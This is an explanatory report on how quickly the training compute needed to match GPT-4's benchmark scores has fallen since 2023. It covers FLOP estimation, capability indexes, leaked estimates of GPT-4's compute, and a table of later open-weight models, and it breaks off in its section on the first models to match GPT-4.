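# How fast the training compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen since 2023

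## GPT-4, training compute and the question of catch-up

GPT-4 is a large language model that takes in text and images and writes text in reply. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations. Other developers have since matched its test scores with a small fraction of that compute. The *catch-up rate* is the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a fixed score drops each year. A high rate means that many developers will soon be able to produce an ability that only the richest can produce today.

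### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units and the connections between them. The strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. To set the weights, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake.

A language model learns from examples of text by guessing the next token, which is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given the words "the capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct one more likely. The *loss* is the average penalty for bad guesses, and training is the process of reducing it.

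Developers train a model in two stages. In *pre-training*, they train it on an enormous and varied body of text. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is good only at continuing text. *Post-training* covers everything after that. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training has usually taken far less computation than pre-training, but since early 2025 a growing share of the improvement has come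 from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A model with more parameters needs more operations for each token, so the total grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. People also use "compute" to mean the speed of a chip or the chips themselves. The usual figure for a model counts only its final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and the training of any other model whose outputs ended up in the data.

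Counting operations instead of dollars separates improvements in algorithms from falling hardware prices. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits the path from budget to performance into two steps. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Both have improved, and a dollar figure combines them. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but some of that drop came from cheaper computing. The decline in operations since GPT-4 has a precedent in image classification. According to an earlier estimate that the paper cites, the operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a factor of more than forty.

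More training compute has usually meant better scores, and the best evidence for this concerns the loss. Researchers have found that it follows a power law, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives in the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If b were −0.05 (a value picked only for illustration), ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would cut what remained by 11% again. The returns diminish, but they are regular enough to plan around. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from it.

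Abilities follow compute less regularly. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Most of the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. On some tasks, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern. There is therefore a strong tendency for ability to rise with compute, despite exceptions, and developers have relied heavily on it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

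### GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then post-trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was a large improvement over GPT-3.5, the company's previous model. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

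GPT-4 also had clear weaknesses. It made up facts, and its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces put it below the fifth percentile of contestants. Guzman's (2023) release-day news report, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, gave about equal weight to the exam results and the remaining limitations.

OpenAI compared GPT-4's base model with the post-trained version on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average. Post-training therefore contributed little to these scores. This makes them useful for measuring compute, because they depend mostly on the pre-training run, which used most of the operations.

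OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 does not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, or how the company built the dataset and trained the model on it. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models. It still had not disclosed even the amount of training data more than a year later, when Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) scored the company for a transparency index. Any figure for GPT-4's training compute is therefore an outsider's estimate.

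Current models are far ahead of GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the original GPT-4 scores about 126, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scores about 161. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the frontier's recent pace at 14 points a year, so the 35-point gap amounts to two and a half years of progress.

OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through its own servers and kept the weights private. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model, such as the Llama 2 models Meta released in July 2023. The difference matters a good deal for the spread of abilities, because a company can close a service or refuse a customer but cannot recall weights it has released. Users can also remove the safeguards of a downloaded model more easily. By November 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year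 behind the leading closed ones, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Newcomers can also skip training if an open-weight model at the level they want already exists. The compute needed to reproduce an ability therefore matters most while only closed models have it, as was true of GPT-4's abilities at first and is generally true of the most advanced ones.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

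People use the phrase "algorithmic progress" for two quantities that can differ widely. One is the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls. Suppose lab A is the first to reach some score S, using 100 units of compute, and a year later lab B reaches S with 20 units, the fewest anyone has used so far. The catch-up rate for S over that year is 100 divided by 20, or fivefold. If B had taken two years, the yearly factor would have been the square root of five, about 2.2. Calculating the rate requires only the models' scores, their release dates and estimates of their compute.

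*Frontier algorithmic progress* is the gain in the most advanced models' abilities, at a given amount of compute, that comes from better methods and data. In the example, it concerns what a leading lab could do with 100 or more units in the second year. That depends on how B got down to 20 units, so it can't be worked out from the numbers 100 and 20 alone.

Suppose first that B found methods that work equally well at every scale. Then 100 units of compute in the second year achieve as much as 500 did in the first, and a lab with a budget of 100 will end up well above S. Researchers call the 500 units the lab's "effective compute", which Epoch AI explains as actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In this case, the catch-up rate and the progress at the frontier are both fivefold.

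Now suppose instead that B trained its model on answers written by A's model, a technique known as distillation. The catch-up rate rightly includes the compute this saves, but a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI notes that this sort of distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing level of ability without raising the level achievable with the largest budgets. The catch-up rate is still fivefold, but there may have been no progress at the frontier.

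Or perhaps A was wasteful. If a careful lab could have reached S with 40 units when A used 100, then a year of better methods accounts for a factor of two, and the rest of the fivefold drop reflects A's inefficiency. The drop can also understate the gain from better methods, because some methods save proportionally more in large training runs than in small ones. A lab that uses 1,000 units would gain more from those methods than B's result suggests.

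Frontier progress is also much harder to observe than catch-up. Measuring it directly would require comparing a new model with a run that nobody carried out, such as GPT-4 trained with ten times the compute but only the techniques of its day. Catch-up can be observed in publicly released models. It is also more relevant to predicting when a given ability will spread, because latecomers can use distillation or other shortcuts without advancing the frontier.

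### Why the rate matters

Leading developers normally keep their lead when the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance. The same improvement that lets a small lab match last year's best model lets a large lab build a better one this year, so the small lab keeps reaching levels that the large one has already passed.

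This changes when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, further efficiency gains barely helped the leaders, while latecomers could keep catching up. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors slowly lose their advantage under such a ceiling.

Their paper covers ceilings in the tasks themselves, not an agreement to stop training more capable models, but such a pause would put the leaders in a similar position. They would forgo the performance effect, while the access effect would continue for as long as somebody kept finding ways to reduce training compute. Rivals and open developers could then reach the leaders' level with the compute they already have.

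How soon a rival catches up depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls. Suppose a rival has 5 units of compute and wants to reach score S, which requires 100 units on the day the leaders stop. If the requirement falls fivefold a year, it drops to 20 units after one year and 4 after two, so the rival reaches S a little before the end of the second year. At twofold a year the wait is more than four years, and at tenfold it is about sixteen months.

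A company or government deciding whether to join a pause would see these cases very differently. Four years might be enough for a serious programme of safety research, or for negotiations with the countries that stayed out. Sixteen months may not be, and a leader who expects rivals to catch up that quickly, and perhaps overtake it, gives up a lot by stopping. Falling compute requirements also weaken a legal limit on training compute, because developers can train more capable models each year with the same number of operations. The authorities must either lower the limit or accept that it will restrict less each year.

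The rate would matter even without a pause. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors and spread later, and they think governments and developers can use the interval to prepare defences. Epoch AI describes the case that worries people most: if progress is fast and easy to copy, then soon after the leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

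However, a particular rival would need more compute than the lowest amount known to reach a score, because the most efficient developer in the world holds that record. Large training runs take skilled engineers as well as chips. In the simplest version of their argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone benefits equally from each improvement. They relax that assumption later in the paper because the leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019. A rival without the people or the know-how will lag behind the record by an unknown margin. A pause might also slow improvements in the record, because the leaders produce many of the methods and model outputs that others learn from.

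GPT-4 is a convenient baseline for measuring the decline. It stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days, longer than any model since, so every other developer had the same target for most of a year. More than three years of later models now provide a record of how much training compute they needed to match it. However, OpenAI never published GPT-4's own training compute, the starting figure for the comparison.

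## Setting the target score and estimating the compute

Showing that a later model matched GPT-4 with less compute requires choosing a score that counts as a match and estimating how many operations each model took to train. OpenAI published many scores for GPT-4, but a later model can match it on one test and fall well short on another, and the result of a single test can depend on the wording of the prompt. A simple multiplication gives a good estimate of the training compute for many of the later models, but the estimate for GPT-4 relies on leaked information.

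### GPT-4's scores on four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's score | Help in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects (multiple choice) | 86.4% | Five solved examples |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | 92.0% | Five solved examples with the reasoning written out |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 67.0% | None |
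| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry (multiple choice) | about 39% | Solved examples with the reasoning written out |

OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The GPQA score comes from the paper that introduced that benchmark in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release. Experts in the three sciences wrote the GPQA questions. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%, not far below GPT-4's 39%.

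OpenAI included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's pre-training data. This probably helped GPT-4 with the test problems, which are of the same kind. A later model whose developer did not do this would need somewhat more general mathematical ability to reach 92%. OpenAI also found that parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

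### Two capability indexes

Each of these tests covers a narrow range of skills, so researchers also use capability indexes, which combine many results into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes one called the Intelligence Index. As of December 2025, the index was a plain average of ten benchmark scores. On that version, GPT-4 scored 21.5, compared with 8.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight Chinese model from September 2025.

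This average favours recent models. Some of the ten benchmarks involve using software tools over many steps, which hardly any developer trained for in early 2023. Several are newer than GPT-4, so OpenAI could not have prepared for them. A score of 21.5 is therefore fairly easy for a newer model to reach, and the compute needed to reach it may have fallen faster than the compute needed to match GPT-4 at the things it was good at. Artificial Analysis also estimated some of the older models' scores, and it is unclear how. It changes the mix of tests over time too, so 21.5 can't be compared with a score from a different version.

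Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale that allows for how hard each benchmark is. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores σ(0), or 50%. If its capability is far below the difficulty, it scores close to 0%, and if it is far above, close to 100%. The slope α controls how abruptly the score climbs in between. It is high when the questions in a benchmark are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can then answer most of them.

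Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Many models took several of the same tests, so even two models with no test in common can be compared. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, multiplied by α, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. They set both by fixing D at 0 and α at 1 for WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

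GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale. For WinoGrande, the formula predicts a score of σ(1.60), or 83%, and OpenAI reported 87.5%. That error of four or five points is small for this fit, which is typically off by about ten points across all benchmarks. So another model with a capability of 1.60 is about as good as GPT-4 overall but might score ten points higher on programming and ten points lower on general knowledge. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tend to score higher than the formula predicts on a programming benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

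Claude 2.0 scores 1.40 on the scale, a little below GPT-4, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus score just above GPT-4, at 1.66 and 1.67. The best available models have gained about 0.55 a year, so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini equals about six weeks of that progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers and newer data.

The scale from Ho and colleagues seems the better of the two indexes for tracking compute. It includes many of the older benchmarks that developers cared about in 2023, and it does not treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one. Its weakness is that many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways.

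### What counts as a match

A model is *GPT-4-level* on a benchmark or index if it scores at least as well as the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Several choices affect which model reaches that score first.

A model's score depends partly on the prompt. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer to give, and on mathematics problems it usually does better if it writes out its reasoning first. Developers use different setups, and even OpenAI's own comparisons mixed them. GPT-4 was given 25 solved examples on a set of grade-school science questions and three on a reading test, while Google's PaLM was given eight and one. When Ho and colleagues had several results for the same model under different setups, they took the highest. This is reasonable, but it favours models that many people have tested. For example, a model that would score 85% on MMLU with one prompt and 87% with another counts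 as a match for GPT-4 only if somebody tried the second prompt.

"GPT-4" can also mean several models. The benchmark scores in OpenAI's report are for the base model, but customers got the post-trained version, so an independent tester who repeats the benchmarks is measuring a slightly different model. The two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, but may not do so on programming or mathematics. OpenAI later released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and a developer who advertises "GPT-4-level" performance may mean any of these models. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the scale from Ho and colleagues. Using it as the target would raise the required score by 0.17, or nearly four months of progress at the frontier.

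Another problem is saturation, when models get so close to the top score that their scores barely distinguish them. The curve relating capability to score is S-shaped, so a small difference in scores near the top can reflect a large difference in capability. On WinoGrande, a model needs 0.16 more capability to go from 50% to 54%, but 0.3 more to go from 83% to 87%. GPT-5 is more than one unit of capability above GPT-4, yet the formula predicts that it will score only ten points higher on WinoGrande. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse because some correct answers are marked wrong, which lowers the real ceiling below 100%. GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K and 86.4% on MMLU, so later models have little room to do visibly better on either.

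Chance also affects scores, especially on short tests. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points. If GPT-4 and another model were equally good at this kind of problem, one could still easily score 62% and the other 70% because of which problems were on the test. MMLU has thousands of questions, so chance moves the score by well under a point.

Because of this noise, researchers often use ranges or round-number thresholds. In one check, Ho and colleagues grouped models into bands 0.3 wide. The band from 1.4 to 1.7 includes GPT-4, but also models only as good as Claude 2.0, which may have needed much less compute. A threshold of 20 on the Intelligence Index would also include models slightly worse than GPT-4. Requiring a model to score at least as high as GPT-4 avoids this, but then a difference of a point or two can change the date of the first match. It is sensible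 to apply this strict rule to several benchmarks and at least one index, and to distrust any match that appears on only one of them.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the group's database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. In the *forward pass*, the model makes a prediction. For each token, it multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. In training, a *backward pass* then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or about four more per parameter, for a total of six. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time.

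The rule is approximate. It leaves out the part of the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it that depends on the length of the text rather than the number of parameters. Its estimate is therefore somewhat too low for a model trained on very long passages.

When the developer has not published the parameters or the tokens, the hardware may give the answer:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

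Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is usually between 30% and 50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, Epoch AI estimates the compute of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

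Epoch AI prefers to count parameters and tokens when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation and may also require guessing the number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and for one medical language model, uncertainty about the format alone could change the estimate fourfold.

### Two worked estimates

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives

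6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

which is a little under a third of the estimate for GPT-4. Llama 3 70B is a *dense* model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Much of such a network consists of separate blocks called experts, and for each token a small component selects a few of them and leaves the rest idle. The name gives both sizes: about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Only the active parameters do any work, so only they belong in the formula. With the more exact figure of 3.3 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the result is

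6 × 3.3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7×10^23 FLOP

or about a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Adding 10% as a generous allowance for post-training brings it to 7.8×10^23. Anyone who used all 30 billion parameters by mistake would get about 6.5×10^24, slightly more than for Llama 3 70B.

Both estimates should be accurate to well within a factor of two, because the companies published the inputs. Many closed models have no published inputs, so Epoch AI has estimated the compute of some of them from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose scores and compute are both known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

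The method is useless for measuring catch-up, though an average error of that size would be tolerable for many purposes. It assumes that models with equal scores used similar amounts of compute, and measuring catch-up means finding out how far that has stopped being true. In Epoch AI's test, one of the Llama 3 models had a true figure of 6.3×10^24, the same as the estimate for Llama 3 70B, but the curve put it at 2.0×10^25. That is almost exactly GPT-4's figure, so the estimate would have hidden the whole saving. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the curve gave 4.6 times the true amount.

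Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude such estimates from any study of benchmarks and compute. This rules out its figures for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the record of declining compute has to rely mainly on open-weight models. If a closed model matched GPT-4 with less compute than any of them, the record will not include it.

### GPT-4's own compute

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. It used the hardware method and took its information about the chips and the length of the run from what it calls "secondhand reporting".

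Much of what outsiders believe about GPT-4's construction comes from leaks in the summer of 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. More detailed figures also circulated online. According to these, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, with a utilisation of 32% to 36%. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the same 90 to 100 days on the basis of Epoch AI's database. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, according to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Using the middle of each range,

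25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP

and the ends of the ranges give 1.9×10^25 and 2.4×10^25.

The leaked figures also allow compute to be calculated from parameters and tokens. They describe a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for each token, and a training set of about 13 trillion tokens. Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is 2.2×10^25 again. This agreement provides only limited support for the estimate, because all the numbers have the same origin and whoever compiled them may have calculated some from the others.

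Inflection, another AI developer, provides one check from outside the leaks. It stated that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's training compute, and it had earlier given a figure of 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. If the two Inflection models took about the same amount, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 took about 2.5×10^25 FLOP. However, Inflection may have based its comparison on the same leaks.

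### How far the estimates could be off

Epoch AI gives every entry in its database one of three confidence labels. It describes "Confident" entries as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" entries within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" entries within a factor of 30, in either direction. These are 90% intervals, so about one entry in ten should fall outside its range. The label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model can have a low-confidence label even if its compute is well established.

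Epoch AI gives GPT-4's training compute as an example of an estimate it would typically rate "Speculative". Taken literally, that rating means the true figure could be anywhere from 7×10^23 to 6×10^26 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about as much compute as the low end of that range, so the compute needed may not have fallen between the two models.

But neither end is believable if the leaks are even roughly right about the hardware. At the leaked utilisation, 25,000 A100s would have finished the smaller run in three days and the larger one in more than seven years. If OpenAI had 15,000 to 30,000 chips, ran them for 60 to 120 days and achieved 30% to 50% utilisation, the total would be between 0.7×10^25 and 4.9×10^25, even if every error went in the same direction. That is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's estimate. A factor of two or three is a more sensible allowance than thirty, provided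 the leaks aren't badly wrong.

If GPT-4's true training compute is 4.2×10^25 FLOP, every later model's saving relative to GPT-4 is twice as large as estimated, but the comparisons among the later models stay the same.

Errors in the later models' compute estimates matter more, because the record at any time belongs to the model with the lowest estimate. An estimate that is much too high usually makes no difference because another model holds the record, but one that is much too low sets a false record. In a database of hundreds of models, a few estimates are bound to be much too low, and a search for the minimum selects those.

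Epoch AI's database contained wrong compute figures for at least two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Errors like these pushed one calculation of the yearly decline up to about 200-fold, several times the corrected result. Before accepting that a model holds the record, recalculating its compute by hand from the developer's published parameter and token counts is worth the few minutes it takes, because a tenfold error in an open-weight model's entry is easy to spot.

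### What the figures leave out

The figure for a final training run is much smaller than the amount of compute a developer needs to produce the model. Before the run, the developer tests ideas on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total for developing a model is between 1.2 and 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence is thin but consistent enough to be useful:

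- The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added about 14% to the compute of the main run.
- The developers of BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, spent about 63% of their compute on smaller models.
- Meta put the total cost of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run.

If the same range holds for GPT-4, OpenAI used between 2.5×10^25 and 8.4×10^25 operations to develop it, and 4.6×10^25 at the median.

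Final runs take an even smaller share of a whole company's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The $5 billion total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last three months of the year. The total also covers basic research and experiments for models that did not yet exist, so multiplying GPT-4's figure by ten would be wrong.

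Predictions of catch-up depend partly on how much of this experimentation a latecomer can avoid. Epoch AI points out that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. But a developer with only 7×10^23 operations available could not count on producing another Qwen3-30B-A3B, because that amount allows for no experiments or failed attempts.

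The main compute figures also leave out most post-training, because Epoch AI generally records the compute for fine-tuning separately. This hardly matters for the models of 2023 and 2024, since their post-training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. It matters more for *reasoning models*, which developers train with a great deal of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI allowed for this training to take from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute for the company's first reasoning models. Some later models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used a lot more. A comparison based on pre-training alone therefore makes reasoning models look as if they needed less compute than they did.

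Epoch AI also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although recent chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Two runs with the same number of FLOP can therefore take quite different amounts of chip time. The count is the right measure for a law that limits operations, but it misses the time that a developer with a fixed number of chips saves by using 8-bit numbers.

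The figure for a student model does not include the compute used to train its teacher. If a developer trains Llama 3 70B further, Epoch AI includes Meta's original training run in the new model's total. If the developer trains a new model from scratch on text that Llama 3 70B wrote, the total covers only the new model. Epoch AI has itself asked whether it should include the larger model too. The answer depends on whether the developer can download a suitable teacher or pay for access to one. Without such access, the developer would have to train the teacher first, which would take far more compute than the published figure suggests.

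## Which models reached GPT-4's scores, and with how much compute

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It took nearly twice GPT-4's training compute. Less than five months later, Microsoft released Phi-4, which scores higher than both and took about 4% of GPT-4's compute. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, no model with both an index score and a compute estimate had matched GPT-4 with less compute than Phi-4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took 2.6% of GPT-4's compute, probably matches GPT-4 too, but Epoch AI gives it no index score.

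Individual benchmarks are less tidy. Phi-4 narrowly misses GPT-4's score on MMLU, and it does very badly on a test of factual recall.

### The models and their scores

The compute figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates. Most can be calculated from the parameter and token counts in the same row. GPT-4's parameter and token counts are leaked figures. A dash marks a missing number.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's | Index | GPQA | MMLU |
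|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 1.8T (280B) | 13T | 2.1×10^25 | 100% | 126.0 | 33% | 86.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | 70B | 2T | 8.1×10^23 | 4% | 113.1 | 25% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 47B (13B) | – | 7.7×10^23 | 4% | 117.7 | 29% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 70B | 15T | 7.9×10^24 | 38% | 122.7 | 38% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236B (21B) | 8.1T | 1.0×10^24 | 5% | 124.4 | 42% | – |
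| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 72B | 7T | 3.0×10^24 | 14% | 125.7 | 38% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8×10^25 | 181% | 129.1 | 51% | 87.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 123B | – | 2.1×10^25 | 100% | 127.6 | 49% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72B | 18T | 7.8×10^24 | 37% | 129.4 | 49% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sep 2024 | 32B | 18T | 3.5×10^24 | 17% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sep 2024 | 14B | 18T | 1.6×10^24 | 8% | – | 43% | 79.9% |
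| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 70B | – | 6.9×10^24 | 33% | 127.5 | 49% | 86.3% |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 14B | 10T | 9.3×10^23 | 4.4% | 131.2 | 56% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 3.3×10^24 | 16% | 133.1 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3 | Jan 2025 | 24B | – | 1.2×10^24 | 6% | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 27B | 14T | 2.3×10^24 | 11% | 131.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Apr 2025 | 30B (3B) | 36T | 6.5×10^23 | 3.1% | – | – | – |
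| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 21B (3.6B) | – | 5.5×10^23 | 2.6% | – | – | – |

Epoch AI produced the GPQA scores for the models up to Mistral Large 2, using a subset of the questions called GPQA Diamond. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the scores for the later models. Both sources used the same style of test, and their results for GPT-4o differ by less than two points, so the column is reasonably consistent. Epoch AI's GPT-4 score of 33% is for the June 2023 version; the paper that introduced GPQA reported 39% for GPT-4.

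The MMLU scores were measured less consistently. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were tested with five solved examples before each question, but Abdin and colleagues used a different setup for the other models.

### Near misses in 2023 and early 2024

Meta released Llama 2 70B four months after GPT-4. It scored 13 points lower than GPT-4 on the index, equal to almost a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. It scored 25% on GPQA, the same as random guessing. Meta used only about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute to train it, so a large gap is unsurprising.

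More compute alone did not close the gap with GPT-4. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, released Falcon-180B. Training it took 3.8×10^24 FLOP, nearly five times as much as Llama 2 70B, but it scored two points lower.

By the end of 2023, other developers were getting higher scores from similar amounts of compute. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 117.4 with 6.1×10^23 FLOP. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral AI, scored 117.7 with an estimated 4% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Mixtral "Speculative", so the 4% figure could be badly wrong. Both models scored more than eight points below GPT-4.

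Llama 3 70B came closer in April 2024. It has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on more than seven times as many tokens. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 7.9×10^24 FLOP, an average of the 6.3×10^24 obtained by counting parameters and tokens and the 9.8×10^24 obtained by counting chip hours. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, Llama 3 70B solved 22% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 21%. Llama 3 70B was also five points ahead on GPQA, which is within the margin of error, but it was three points behind the original GPT-4 on the index.

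Three months later Meta updated the model to Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 125.5, half a point below GPT-4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it got 83.6% on MMLU with five solved examples and 86.0% when it wrote out its reasoning instead, both below GPT-4's 86.4%.

### The first matches saved no compute

Llama 3.1 405B was released on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Meta published its parameter count, token count and pre-training compute, so the estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP is one of the most reliable in the table. It is 1.8 times the estimate for GPT-4 and almost fifty times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

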